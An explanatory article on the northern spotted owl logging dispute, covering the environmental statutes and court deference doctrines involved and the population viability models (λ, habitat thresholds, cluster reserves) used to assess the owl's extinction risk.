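# The northern spotted owl dispute: conservation science in court and in politics

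## The owl, the forests and the laws that made biology decisive

The northern spotted owl is a medium-sized brown owl found in conifer forests along the Pacific coast, from southwestern British Columbia through Washington and Oregon into northern California. It nests in the cavities and broken tops of big trees and hunts small mammals at night over a wide area. It lives mostly in old growth, which is forest with large old trees, several canopy layers and a lot of dead wood.

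The same trees were also very valuable, because an old Douglas-fir yields far more high-grade lumber than a young one. By the 1980s, private owners had cut most of the old forest on their land. Much of what remained belonged to the federal government, and many sawmill towns depended on buying its timber. Around 1990, forecasts that continued cutting would wipe out the owl helped to stop most logging of old forest on federal land in the region.

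Two of the agencies involved sold timber. The Forest Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, runs the national forests and grasslands, which it says cover 192 million acres nationwide. The Bureau of Land Management, in the Department of the Interior, holds more timberland in western Oregon. The Fish and Wildlife Service, also in Interior, decides which land animals and plants need protection from extinction, and other federal agencies must consult it before they do anything that might harm those species.

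### A young science of extinction

The forecasts came from population viability analysis (PVA), which uses birth, death and habitat data to estimate a population's future size or its risk of extinction. The simplest model uses one number, lambda (λ), the factor by which a population multiplies each year, so N animals become λ<sup>t</sup>N after t years. If λ is below 1, the population shrinks. Small differences in λ matter over long periods. After a century, a λ of 0.99 leaves 37 percent of the animals, and a λ of 0.97 leaves just under 5 percent.

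A small population can also die out by chance, even if its average λ is 1 or higher. If only five young survive in a remnant population, there is a one in sixteen chance that all five are the same sex. Hard winters, disease and inbreeding add to the danger. Many PVA programs therefore repeatedly simulate the population, with random births and deaths, and count how many runs end in extinction. Recovery planners do not always take these chance threats seriously. Carroll, Lacy and colleagues (2019), in *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis*, attribute this to the habits of traditional wildlife management, which deals with large populations over short periods.

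Most of this was new in the 1980s. *The conservation genetics juggling act*, a review of one branch of the field, dates the main surge of interest in small populations to the late 1970s and 1980s, when better computers and molecular genetics let researchers test their theories. A series of books by the biologist Michael Soulé and his colleagues brought those researchers together. Soulé defined viability as the minimum conditions a population needs to persist and adapt over the long term, following Shaffer's earlier idea of a minimum viable population. Biologists still have not agreed on one way to measure it. *A comparison of population viability measures* lists several candidates, including the mean time to extinction and the probability of extinction, and finds none that works across a broad range of questions.

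However good its data, a population viability analysis cannot determine how much risk people should accept. Policy choices explained a fair part of the disagreement between two teams that planned the Mexican wolf's recovery from similar data and with similar methods. In 2013 the first team proposed a population of 750 wolves in the United States; in 2017 the second settled on 320. Carroll and colleagues, several of whom had served on one or both teams, ran each set of assumptions through the same model. Biological inputs, such as the share of females that pair, accounted for 40 to 46 percent of the explained difference in results. Policy choices, such as the size at which managers would cap the population, accounted for 20 to 31 percent, and the remainder mixed the two. The split depends on how one classifies each input, and Carroll and colleagues found that a different grouping gave policy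 more weight.

### What the statutes required

Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, the Fish and Wildlife Service first decides whether a species is endangered (in danger of extinction), threatened (likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future) or neither. It must decide "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available", where "commercial data" means only data on trade in the species. Congress added "solely" in 1982 because it wanted to keep economic factors out of listing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Endangered Species Act (ESA), “Sound Science,” and the Courts* (2003). The conference report on the amendments, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, refers to decisions based "solely upon biological criteria". Part of the motive, according to Carroll and colleagues, was a fear that agencies that considered costs would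 declare species recovered too early.

The Fish and Wildlife Service can consider economic costs later, for instance when it designates critical habitat (areas essential to a listed species), but by then the listing has taken effect. Any federal agency that plans an action must consult the Service on whether the action is likely to jeopardize the species or damage its critical habitat. For the owl, this requirement applied to timber sales throughout its range.

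Everyone in the dispute knew from the snail darter case that listing a species could stop a project. In August 1973 the biologist David Etnier found the small fish in a stretch of the Little Tennessee River that a new dam was going to flood. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed it two years later, and in 1978 the Supreme Court held that the Endangered Species Act forbade finishing the nearly complete dam. Congress later let the project go ahead, and biologists went on to find the fish at nine other sites. The Congressional Research Service's *The Endangered Species Act and “Sound Science”* (2013) treats the episode as a warning that discoveries are biased toward the places people search, since Etnier searched that stretch partly because of the dam.

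Courts have set a modest standard for the "best available" data. An agency need not run new studies to fill a gap, and it may rely on imperfect ones, but it may not ignore better information that already exists. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many cases against federal agencies, described the standard as the best data available, "not the best scientific data possible". Several of the leading rulings came after the main owl cases, as did the 1994 policy under which the Fish and Wildlife Service asks three outside specialists to review each proposed listing.

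The Act also sets no threshold of risk. Biologists may be able to estimate that a species has a 60 percent chance of dying out within 100 years, but, as the Congressional Research Service points out, the Act does not specify whether such a species is endangered, threatened or neither. The choice of period matters too, since an action that is safe over ten years may be ruinous over a hundred.

The second law applied to the national forests whether or not a species was listed as threatened or endangered. In September 1982 the Forest Service adopted a planning regulation under a 1974 statute that Congress had amended in 1976. Its viability rule required fish and wildlife habitat to "be managed to maintain viable populations" of native vertebrates. It defined a viable population as one with enough breeding animals to ensure its continued existence. Those animals had to be "well distributed in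 the planning area", so a remnant in one corner of a forest would not qualify. The rule did not specify how likely the population's survival had to be, or over how many years.

Planners had to put this into practice through management indicator species, animals whose numbers are supposed to reflect the effects of logging and other activities on the wider community. They had to estimate how each alternative plan would affect these species and afterwards monitor their populations. The Forest Service used the spotted owl as its indicator for old growth.

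The choice of indicator species can determine which forest plan scores best. The Congressional Research Service describes a Wisconsin dispute in which planners scored alternative plans by indices that favored ruffed grouse, ground squirrels and other animals of young or broken forest. Logging creates such habitat, so the preferred plan included fairly heavy cutting and little old growth. A different plan would have scored best if the index had included goshawks and barred owls. In the Northwest, the indicator was the northern spotted owl, a bird of old forest, which favored plans that kept more old growth.

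The 1982 rule left some room for timber, since planners had to set habitat objectives for indicator species only to the extent that these were compatible with the forest's other uses. But the rule's opening duty to maintain viable populations had no such qualification, and it became a burden that the agency wanted to drop. When the U.S. Forest Service (2012) replaced the rule, it explained that the new version recognized limits on the agency's authority and on what the land could support. The 1982 rule never applied to the Bureau of Land Management, whose forests come under other statutes.

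The third law, the National Environmental Policy Act, is the oldest. President Nixon signed it on New Year's Day 1970. According to Schiff and Yates in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, it requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects and consider less damaging alternatives. Agencies do this in an environmental impact statement, which the 1982 planning regulation required for every forest plan. The agency had to issue a draft that named its preferred alternative, allow at least three months for public comment, and then issue a final statement and a written record of its decision. An agency that follows the procedure may still choose the most destructive option, but it must publish the effects it expects each option to have on the owl, and lawyers can then compare its decision with those estimates.

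The viability rule and the Endangered Species Act gave opponents of logging a legal standard they would otherwise have lacked. Congress had told the Forest Service to manage for several uses, including timber and wildlife, but that instruction gave judges no standard for ruling that a forest supervisor had chosen too much timber. Many opponents of the timber sales cared about the old forest as a whole, and many defenders cared about mill jobs, but only evidence about whether the owls were dying out could decide a listing, so both sides looked for biologists.

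### How courts review an agency's science

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges ask whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". In practice, this arbitrary-and-capricious review means that judges check whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its decision rationally, rather than deciding for themselves whether a species is dying out.

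The test used to be very easy to pass. Wildermuth (2026), in *The Brave New World of Administrative Law*, describes a 1935 case over Oregon's standards for fruit and vegetable containers. The Supreme Court upheld the standards because the justices could think of plausible reasons for them, whether or not the regulators had given any. From the 1960s, as worry grew that industries had captured their regulators, judges on the D.C. Circuit began to demand detailed explanations, which they called "hard look" review. The Supreme Court endorsed this approach in 1983 in *State Farm*, a case about the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts.

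Under *State Farm* an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely overlooked an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be explained by a difference of view or by expertise. A court can uphold an order only on grounds that the agency itself gave, so an agency with a good reason that it never wrote down will lose. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron’s Redux*, traces this principle to a 1943 case.

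Scholars disagree about how strict this "hard look" review is. Bolinder reads the history as calling for very deferential review, in which courts overturn a decision only if it amounts to a whim. Wildermuth quotes the phrase "a modest burden of explanation" from two scholars who wrote a standard treatise. Others complain that the test is so flexible that judges can apply it to suit their politics.

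Courts defer to agencies even more on technical judgments, a practice known as expertise-based deference. They have said they defer to an "extreme degree" when the dispute is about scientific data, statistics or models. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (2025), courts reject an agency's choice of model only when it bears "no rational relationship" to the data. The usual justification is that agencies employ scientists and courts do not. Some judges seem to base their deference more on the agency's process of drafts, comments and replies.

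Under such deference, the owl's defenders should have had little chance, and an agency that chose one defensible population model over another would probably have been safe. But if courts defer to agencies because of their expertise, an agency that sets its experts aside loses its claim to deference. The D.C. Circuit said in 1984 that agency expertise "deserves deference only when it is exercised". In the same year the Ninth Circuit, which covers the Pacific states, held that an agency may not ignore its own experts' experience and observations without good reason. A judge can apply this rule without knowing any biology, by comparing the biologists' memoranda with the final decision and checking whether the agency explained the difference. The first owl ruling, in 1988, was decided on an unexplained difference of this kind.

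The principle has limits. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, writing with the Trump administration's cuts to the Environmental Protection Agency in mind, wants courts to ask routinely whether an agency still has experts and whether it listened to them. It concedes that courts seldom do. Judges have sometimes accepted political intervention in technical decisions. In a 2013 case, the D.C. Circuit questioned the Environmental Protection Agency's departure from an expert panel's advice but excused it because the advice was too imprecise to require a reasoned answer.

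### After Chevron

During the owl litigation, courts also deferred to agencies on questions of law. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now determine the best reading of a statute themselves.

Courts continued to defer to agencies on facts after *Loper Bright*. Within two months of that ruling, the D.C. Circuit decided *Huntsman Petrochemical*, a challenge to federal limits on ethylene oxide, a chemical that can cause cancer. Texas regulators' estimate of the risk was about 3,000 times lower than the federal one, and the challengers argued that *Loper Bright* required the court to consider the matter afresh. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Makes Clear Loper Bright Did Not End Deference* (2024) reports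 that the court did not mention *Loper Bright*. The court acknowledged that the Texas model might have advantages, found that the agency had explained its choice, and repeated the phrase about an extreme degree of deference.

The effect on questions of law is harder to judge. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, counted 91 decisions from the first 14 months. The agency's reading of the statute prevailed in 52 of them, or 57 percent, compared with more than 70 percent in earlier studies of *Chevron* cases. The agency won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court found that Congress had meant to leave it some discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which the court found the statute unambiguous. The comparison with the *Chevron* years is rough because the older studies selected their cases differently. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working*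 also disputes the paper's suggestion that the old deference has gradually returned. These figures don't measure how courts treat scientific findings.

Wildermuth expects little change for the many decisions in which Congress has told an agency to fill in the details. Courts will ask whether the agency's choice was arbitrary instead of whether it was reasonable, but she doubts that the two tests differ. She is less sure how strict the arbitrariness test will be, because the Supreme Court has applied it inconsistently. The Court examined the agency's reasoning closely in a 2019 case on the census and a 2024 case on air pollution, but was more lenient in a 2025 case on flavored e-cigarettes.

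A new owl case would raise questions of both fact and law. The agency would keep its latitude on findings of fact, such as estimates of survival or of λ. The judge would now decide what "threatened" and "foreseeable future" mean, because those are questions about a statute. Whether this owl, with this λ, is threatened is a mixed question, and Morgan Lewis expects agencies to present such questions as factual and their opponents to present them as legal. The word "viable" would complicate the case further because it stood in a regulation, and courts have a separate doctrine for an agency's reading of its own regulations. Wildermuth thinks that doctrine will survive in a weaker form.

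A later decision might matter more to anyone bringing such a case. On May 29, 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that a lower court had given an agency too little deference over an environmental impact statement, according to SCOTUSblog. Courts must now give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and detail of these statements. The majority called the National Environmental Policy Act a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", which a Columbia Law School commentary quotes as the basis of the ruling. Plaintiffs who say that an agency left something out of its analysis of a species therefore have a harder case to make than in 1990.

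### Outline of the dispute

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970 | President Nixon signs the National Environmental Policy Act |
| 1973 | Congress passes the Endangered Species Act |
| 1982 | Congress adds "solely" to the listing test; the Forest Service adopts the viability rule |
| 1988 | A federal judge rejects the Fish and Wildlife Service's refusal to list the owl |
| 1990 | The Fish and Wildlife Service lists the owl as threatened |
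| 1991 | A federal judge halts most timber sales in owl habitat on the region's national forests |
| 1992 | A cabinet-level committee exempts some Bureau of Land Management sales from the Endangered Species Act |
| 1994 | The Clinton administration adopts the Northwest Forest Plan, and a federal judge upholds it |
| 2012 | The Forest Service replaces the viability rule |
| 2013 | The Fish and Wildlife Service approves an experiment in removing barred owls, a competing species |
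| 2024 | The Fish and Wildlife Service approves a much larger removal program |

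## Mathematical models of the owl's extinction risk

*History of Demographic Studies in the Management of the Northern Spotted Owl* (Gutierrez, Forsman and colleagues, 1996) reports that the Forest Service first used the owl's birth and death rates for planning in a 1988 environmental impact statement. The agency's model sorted female owls by age, gave each age group its own rates of survival and breeding, and projected the population forward, but it did not represent the forest. Over the next few years, biologists added the owls' search for territories and mates, continued logging, and eventually maps of real habitat.

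Much of this work started from two papers by Russell Lande, a biologist then at the University of Chicago. In 1987 he showed that a territorial animal can die out while some of its habitat remains. In 1988 he applied this kind of analysis to the northern spotted owl.

### From birth and death rates to λ

The simplest owl models count only females and assume that they start breeding at two. This year's adults are last year's adults that survived, plus the females that hatched two years ago and have lived through both years since. If the population multiplies by λ each year, then for every adult female two years ago there were λ last year and there are λ² now. So

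λ² = sλ + s₀s₁b

where s is the yearly survival of adults, s₀ and s₁ are survival in the first and second years of life, and b is the number of daughters an adult female fledges each year.

In *A Conservation Strategy for the Northern Spotted Owl*, the report of a committee set up by four federal agencies, Thomas, Forsman and colleagues (1990) solved this equation for banded owls in the Six Rivers National Forest in northwestern California. Adult survival was 0.903 a year, and they used the same figure for second-year birds. First-year survival was 0.138, and adult females fledged an average of 0.335 daughters a year. The last term is therefore 0.138 × 0.903 × 0.335, or about 0.042. The positive solution is λ = 0.947, a decline of 5.3 percent a year.

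This estimate had a wide margin of error. Following Lande, the committee multiplied the uncertainty in each rate by the sensitivity of λ to that rate, then combined the results. The standard error was 0.027, which gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.893 to 1.000. A one-sided test narrowly rejected the hypothesis that the population was stable.

Thomas and colleagues then repeated the calculation with a first-year survival of 0.290, the rate for owls hatched in 1985. They thought this figure might be more reliable because observers had more time to resight those birds, although there were only 17. λ rose to 0.991, with an interval of 0.914 to 1.069, so they could no longer rule out a stable or growing population. If the rates stayed constant for 20 years, the first estimate would mean losing two-thirds of the owls and the second about a sixth. Thomas and colleagues warned against projecting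 λ forward like this, because survival and breeding rates change.

In a stable population, λ is 1 and the equation becomes 1 − s = s₀s₁b. First-year survival would then have to be 0.097 / (0.903 × 0.335), or about 0.32, which is more than twice the lower estimate and only a little above the higher one.

Biologists had particular trouble measuring first-year survival because young owls leave home. A banded owl that survives but settles outside the study area looks the same in the records as one that died. *Report of the Scientific Advisory Panel on the Spotted Owl* (Dawson, Ligon and colleagues, 1986) cites radio-tracking studies in which 80 percent of young owls moved less than 12 miles, but 14 percent moved 40 miles or more and one moved 62. If true first-year survival at Six Rivers was 0.32 and observers recorded 0.138, about 57 percent of the surviving young must have settled where nobody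 found them.

Adults almost never left permanently. Biologists recorded one permanent departure in more than 100 bird-years of radio-tracking near Roseburg, Oregon (a bird-year is one adult followed for one year), and one in 60 bird-years in northwestern California. This matters because λ depends most on adult survival. At Six Rivers, a change of one percentage point in adult survival changes λ by almost 0.01, while the same change in first-year survival changes it by about 0.003.

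Thomas and colleagues concluded that missed emigrants had probably not distorted λ much. Their second calculation casts some doubt on this, because a higher first-year survival removed most of the decline. Noon and McKelvey (1996) report in *Management of the Spotted Owl* that later analysts used radio-tracking to correct for emigrants and still found a decline.

The Forest Service had dealt with the same problem in 1988 by raising its figure for first-year survival. Simberloff (1989), in *Book Reviews* in the ornithological journal *The Condor*, pointed out that the agency's biologists had observed a rate of 0.11 in a small sample. With that rate their model predicted a very steep decline, but counts at a sample of sites had fallen by only 1.1 percent a year between 1972 and 1978. They therefore raised the rate to 0.38, which made the model match the observed decline. The agency told a critic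 that the change made the results better reflect many researchers' perceptions.

Simberloff, who had served on Dawson's panel, thought no ordinary journal would have accepted this. There was some case for correcting the rate upward, because emigration biases it downward. But a model tuned to match a slow decline in the 1970s cannot show whether the decline was faster in the 1980s. The Forest Service nonetheless used the model to compare its management options.

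The agency then used its findings to rate the owl's chance of survival over 15, 50, 100 and 150 years, on a scale from "very high" to "very low". Simberloff objected that the agency never attached a probability to any rating or explained how it had combined the various threats. The Forest Service acknowledged that there were no accepted scientific rules for combining them and described the ratings as reasoned judgments.

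### Lande's habitat threshold

A λ below 1 means that a population is shrinking, but λ alone is not enough to work out how much forest the owls need. Lande's 1987 model links population growth to the amount of forest through young owls' search for a place to live.

One model divides a landscape into territory-sized sites. A share h of the sites is suitable, and owls occupy a share p of the suitable ones. A young owl can inspect m randomly chosen sites before it dies. The chance that any one site is both suitable and vacant is h(1 − p), so the owl's chance of finding no such site is [1 − h(1 − p)]<sup>m</sup>.

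The population holds steady when just enough young owls succeed to replace the adults that die. Birth and death rates determine how many that is. For a given m, they therefore also determine how much of the landscape must be suitable and vacant. If we call this share 1 − k, then h(1 − p) = 1 − k, which rearranges to

p = 1 − (1 − k)/h

Here k is the species' demographic potential, the share of sites that owls would occupy if the whole landscape were suitable. When h falls to the habitat threshold, 1 − k, occupancy falls to zero.

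A simple example shows why this result was so alarming. Suppose that 40 percent of a landscape is suitable and that owls occupy half of it. Then 20 percent of the landscape is suitable but vacant, so k is 0.8 and the threshold is 20 percent. If loggers cut a quarter of the habitat, 30 percent of the landscape remains suitable. The vacant share has to stay at 20 percent, so the occupied share drops from 20 percent of the landscape to 10. Losing a quarter of the habitat therefore halves the number of owls once the population settles. If logging continues until only 20 percent of the landscape is suitable, the owls die out even though the remaining forest could still support them.

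In Lande's model, young owls can find a home only if enough suitable sites are empty. A defender of logging could reasonably conclude from unoccupied old forest that the owls had more than they needed, but in the model they need those empty sites too.

The threshold depends heavily on m, and nobody knew the value of m. The table below calculates the threshold from the rates that Thomas and colleagues used in their simulations: 0.60 for survival from fledging until the young disperse, 0.77 for survival in the second year, and 0.33 daughters per female per year. If adult survival is 0.92, about 52 percent of dispersing young must find a territory for the population to hold steady. If it is 0.90, which Thomas and colleagues gave as the most current estimate for females, about 66 percent must.

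| Sites a young owl can inspect | Threshold if adult survival is 0.92 | Threshold if adult survival is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 41% |
| 3 | 22% | 30% |
| 5 | 14% | 19% |
| 10 | 7% | 10% |
| 20 | 4% | 5% |

Researchers can instead estimate k by measuring how much of the forest is suitable habitat and how much of that habitat is occupied, which avoids having to know how many sites an owl can inspect. But this works only if the population has already adjusted to the current amount of habitat. If logging has recently pushed owls together, occupancy will be too high and the estimated threshold too low. In the example with round numbers, finding 70 percent of the suitable sites occupied instead of 50 would lower the estimated threshold from 20 percent to 12.

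In 1988, the Forest Service preferred a version of its plan that set aside about 550 areas, each with 1,000 to 2,700 acres of suitable habitat. According to Simberloff, half the owl habitat on national forests in the Pacific Northwest would have been gone after a century under that version. Thomas and colleagues estimated that 32.5 percent of the forested landscape on national forests in Oregon and Washington was suitable in 1990, so halving it would leave about 16 percent. In the simple model, owls survive at that level if they can inspect ten sites, but not if they can inspect only three. The model understates the risk because it ignores the need to find a mate.

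### Finding a mate, and the delay before a crash

Doak (1989), in *Spotted owls and old growth logging in the pacific northwest*, simulated owl populations over the next 100 years under several scenarios of logging and fragmentation. The model included patchy territories and random changes in the environment, which earlier models had mostly ignored. Year-to-year swings in breeding made little difference to the simulated population, but the arrangement of the habitat mattered a lot. Under the Forest Service's proposed logging, the owls died out for every reasonable set of parameter values.

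A team led by Roland Lamberson simulated male and female owls, and Thomas and colleagues published the results in their report. The landscape had 1,000 sites, and the program scattered the suitable ones at random. Each year the pairs produced young, which then dispersed. Young males looked for an empty suitable site, and young females for a site with a single male. A young male could search a fixed share of the landscape, often 2 percent, or 20 sites. Females and displaced adults could search twice as many. A young owl that found no such site died.

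When 25 percent of the sites were suitable and owls could search 3 percent of all sites, large populations settled at a stable size, but small ones died out. When owls could search only 1 percent, even very large populations collapsed. The formula that leaves out the need to find a mate gives a threshold of only 7 percent suitable sites for owls that can search ten sites.

Small populations failed because of an Allee effect, in which animals breed less successfully when they become scarce. If there are few single males, most females never meet one. The owl therefore faced two thresholds, one in the amount of habitat and one in the number of birds. A population with too few birds could die out even though its habitat would have supported a larger one.

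The modelers then let breeding vary at random from year to year and ran each case many times over 250 years. Without random variation, the chance of survival jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, but with it the chance rises over a range of habitat amounts. The owls also need more habitat to have a high chance of survival, such as 90 percent. The rise stayed steep under every assumption the modelers tried. Owls that searched farther could survive with less habitat, but their chance of survival rose just as steeply.

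These results are compatible with Doak's finding that yearly swings matter little. Random variation matters most close to the threshold, and a plan that takes the owls well below it will lead to their extinction whether individual years are good or bad.

Simulated logging produced the most worrying result for anyone monitoring the owls. The modelers removed 4 percent of the remaining habitat each year until 20 percent of the landscape was suitable, with young owls searching 2 percent of the landscape. During the logging, the proportion of suitable sites that were occupied hardly changed, because adults that lost their territories moved into the remaining forest and took vacancies that young owls would otherwise have filled. The young died in unusually large numbers, but a surveyor who checked only whether sites were occupied would have seen a fairly stable population for about 20 years. After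 the logging stopped, the population kept falling for several generations and then leveled off.

In a second run, logging continued until only 4 percent of the landscape was suitable. Occupancy again stayed nearly constant during the logging, but this time the population crashed long after the last cut. Thomas and colleagues thought it would be very hard to distinguish the two cases using data collected while habitat was still disappearing. The Forest Service was monitoring its owls by checking whether designated sites were occupied, so its surveys might have been slow to reveal even a large decline.

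Crowding also complicates the calculation of λ, because it lowers first-year survival while logging continues, and survival partly recovers afterward. A low λ from the late 1980s could therefore mean that the population was shrinking to a smaller stable size or that it was heading for extinction.

### Why clusters of territories do better

The Forest Service's plan relied mostly on small, scattered areas, each for one to three pairs of owls. Lamberson's team built another model to find out whether the same amount of habitat would support more owls if it were grouped into larger blocks. Lamberson, Noon and colleagues later published this work as *Reserve design for territorial species* (*Conservation Biology*, 1994).

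The model included only females and placed their territories in circular clusters. Clusters usually covered 35 percent of the landscape, and no owl could settle between them. As in Doak's model, a young owl had a better chance of finding a territory inside its own cluster than of reaching another. An adult female produced 0.25 daughters in three years out of four and 0.50 in the fourth.

Larger clusters had higher occupancy, although each additional territory raised it less than the one before. A young owl that hatches in a large block has many potential homes nearby, and when a territory holder dies, a neighbor's offspring can replace her. In an isolated territory, a replacement has to cross open country and find the right patch by chance. Noon and McKelvey, who both worked on the owl models, add that clustering reduces the total area needed to support a given number of owls.

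In these simulations, clusters of 20 territories no more than 19 kilometers (12 miles) apart were enough for a stable population. The committee built its reserve plan around those two figures, but it also based them on other evidence. About two-thirds of radio-tagged young owls had traveled at least 12 miles, and the committee also drew on studies of other bird populations to set the 20-pair minimum.

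*Demographic models and reserve designs for the California spotted owl* compared the two designs for a neighboring subspecies in forests with recurring fires, using a simple birth-and-death model and a more detailed simulation. Here too, the owls always survived longer in clustered reserves, seemingly mainly because the chance of recolonizing an empty nest site differs between the two designs. This supports the general preference for clusters, but not the particular figures of 20 pairs and 19 kilometers.

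Those figures depended on some generous assumptions. Noon and McKelvey list four that the committee could not test directly: that reserves would cover 35 percent of the forested landscape, that 60 percent of the land in them would eventually be suitable, that owls could travel between them, and that females would have no trouble finding mates. Under the first two, 21 percent of the landscape would be suitable habitat. In the earlier model with scattered sites, a population could stabilize with 20 percent suitable habitat if young owls searched well, but could collapse even with 25 percent if they searched badly. The plan therefore relied heavily on clustering to make up for the small amount of habitat, and its model left out the Allee effect.

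### Disputes over the assumptions

The biologist M. S. Boyce made some of the earliest criticisms in a 1987 review of the Forest Service's model, written for a paper industry research council. He argued that the model should account for crowding and the layout of the habitat. Thomas and colleagues agreed, but they disagreed with his own illustration, in which breeding declined so gradually at low numbers that the Allee effect never appeared. When they added a territory search like Lande's to Boyce's model, the effect appeared and the results matched their own.

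The assumption of equilibrium was harder to deal with. Lande's model describes where a population will settle once its habitat stops changing, but loggers were still cutting the owl's forest. The modelers responded by simulating the logging itself, which showed why the path to equilibrium matters. Yet when the committee tested its reserve design, it ran the cluster model for no more than 100 years, because it believed decision-makers could not plan further ahead. Noon and McKelvey concede that the committee never rigorously examined whether the owl population would be stable in the longer term.

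The early models also assumed a uniform landscape. Real reserves follow property lines and mountain ridges, and a long or ragged reserve loses more young owls across its edges than a circular one. Noon and McKelvey report that in later simulations with irregular reserves, 20 pairs were stable only if young owls searched efficiently and edge losses were small. In real landscapes a reserve needed room for perhaps 30 to 40 pairs, and a few reserves with more than 100 pairs would make extinction much less likely. The objection was therefore sound, but correcting the mistake meant protecting more forest.

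By 1994 researchers could run their models on maps of actual habitat. A team studying Washington's Olympic Peninsula divided it into hexagons of 1,500 hectares (about 3,700 acres) and linked the amount of old forest in each to owl survival and breeding. Deaths exceeded births in hexagons with less than 30 percent suitable habitat, and births exceeded deaths in those with more than 40 percent. These percentages describe the surroundings of a single pair, while Lande's threshold applies to a whole landscape, so the two are not directly comparable.

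Map-based models needed much more information than the original age-based model, and *Strategies for ecological extrapolation* (Peters, Herrick and colleagues, 2004) uses the owl models to show why this is a drawback. The age-based model needed four numbers, three for survival and one for breeding. A model that tracked individual owls across a map needed 18, even if the map showed only habitat and non-habitat, and distinguishing three kinds of habitat doubled the total. A simple model can go wrong by omitting something important, such as dispersal, but a complex one requires estimates of many things that nobody has measured well, and small errors in them can add up.

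Peters and colleagues thought the four-number model was good enough for the simplest question, whether the owls were declining, because biologists had collected so much data on survival and breeding. Designing reserves required at least some account of dispersal, and there was little data on that. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged that they knew too little about how owls search to predict where the thresholds lay, and wrote that "none of our numbers should be taken as exact measures" of them. They thought that the simulations showed which factors mattered most, and that field studies of the owl should guide the plan.

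Critics sometimes took the models more literally. Noon and McKelvey recall that in congressional hearings and lawsuits, people could change an assumption or a rate to show that the reserves were either too small for the owl or larger than it needed. They reply that this exaggerated the role of the models. Each pair of owls uses thousands of acres and prefers old forest, and the owls cannot persist in very small groups, so any serious plan would have had to protect a great deal of land.

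That is a fair defense of large reserves in general, but it does not justify choosing 20 pairs rather than 40. That choice could affect a large amount of timber, and the simulations were an important part of the evidence for it. Noon had also served on the committee, so he was defending his own work.

Gutierrez and colleagues, who had spent years banding owls, were more wary of the models. They complained that models and demographic data had become "weapons of choice" for the competing sides, and that the public confused population analysis with population modeling. In an analysis, biologists estimate survival from marked birds that they see again over many years, whereas in a model they explore what would happen under certain assumptions and can guess any rates they lack. The distinction is useful, but estimating λ from banded owls also requires an equation and assumptions about which birds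 left and which died.

The most serious disagreement was still over the threshold itself. After a workshop on new banding data in December 1993, Lande told High Country News (1994) that the owl might already be approaching the point of no return, and that the Clinton administration's forest plan would not prevent its extinction. Joseph Zisa, a biologist on the government's owl research team, thought biases in the data had made the results look worse than they were. He said his gut feeling was that the owls had not reached that point.

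The models could not settle the matter because they showed that a threshold probably existed but not where it was. Noon and McKelvey wrote in 1996 that nobody had learned anything more about its location since 1990. They also doubted that the whole range had a single threshold, and suspected that owls in Oregon's Coast Range were already in or below the danger zone while owls in California's Klamath Mountains were not. If so, the owl could vanish from one region and survive in another, and survivors might recolonize the lost region once its forest had grown back.

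## Field studies of habitat and survival

Most of the numbers in the owl models came from field studies. Some biologists searched stands of different ages to find out where owls lived. Others banded owls or fitted them with radio transmitters to learn how far they traveled and how long they survived. The banding data do have the biases that Joseph Zisa suspected, and simple arithmetic shows roughly how large those biases would have to be to explain away the decline. The habitat evidence also has weaknesses, which can exaggerate or hide the owl's need for old forest.

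### What a preference for old forest means

The case for large reserves rested partly on the owl's preference for old forest. Biologists measure such a preference by comparing the places an animal uses with the places it could have used. Milligan, Coates and colleagues (2024), in *Linking resource selection to population performance spatially to identify species' habitat*, did this for the greater sage-grouse, a ground-nesting bird of sagebrush country, along the Nevada-California border. They tracked radio-marked birds from 2003 to 2019. For each location where they found a bird, they picked five random locations within the distance such birds usually traveled, then fitted a model to see which features distinguished the used locations from the random ones.

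In 1990, about a third of the forested land in the national forests of Oregon and Washington was suitable habitat for the northern spotted owl. If owls ignored the forest's age and structure, they would be found in that habitat about a third of the time. If they were found there two-thirds of the time, they would be using it twice as much as expected by chance.

An owl in young forest contradicts the claim that owls can live only in old growth, but not the weaker claim that they prefer it, which means that they use old growth more than its share of the landscape would predict. If many owls bred successfully in younger forest, there would be more suitable habitat than the maps showed, and the population would be further from Lande's threshold, the minimum share of suitable habitat it needs to persist.

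Showing that owls prefer old forest also doesn't establish why they do. Old and young forests differ in more than the age of their trees. Much of the remaining old forest was on federal land, which may have differed from private land in steepness, climate or the number of roads. If owls did better on federal land for one of those reasons, surveys would find more owls in old forest whether or not the age of the trees mattered.

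Byrnes and Dee (2025), in *Causal Inference With Observational Data and Unobserved Confounding Variables*, call the resulting error omitted variable bias. Suppose old trees add two pairs of owls to a tract and a cool climate adds one. If every old tract is cool and every young tract is warm, a survey will find three more pairs in each old tract than in each young one, and an analyst without climate records will credit all three to the trees. In general, if a is the true effect of old forest, b the effect of the missing variable, and c the amount by which the missing variable rises with old forest, the survey's estimate is a + bc instead of a.

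Omitting a confounding variable can also reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Byrnes and Dee imagine a study of fish in which habitat shrinks over the same years that fishing declines. The fish increase, and an analyst without records of fishing concludes that habitat is bad for them. More data of the same kind would not correct the error, because they would still leave out fishing. An analyst would need to know all the confounding variables to work out the size or direction of the bias, and nobody knows all of them for a forest.

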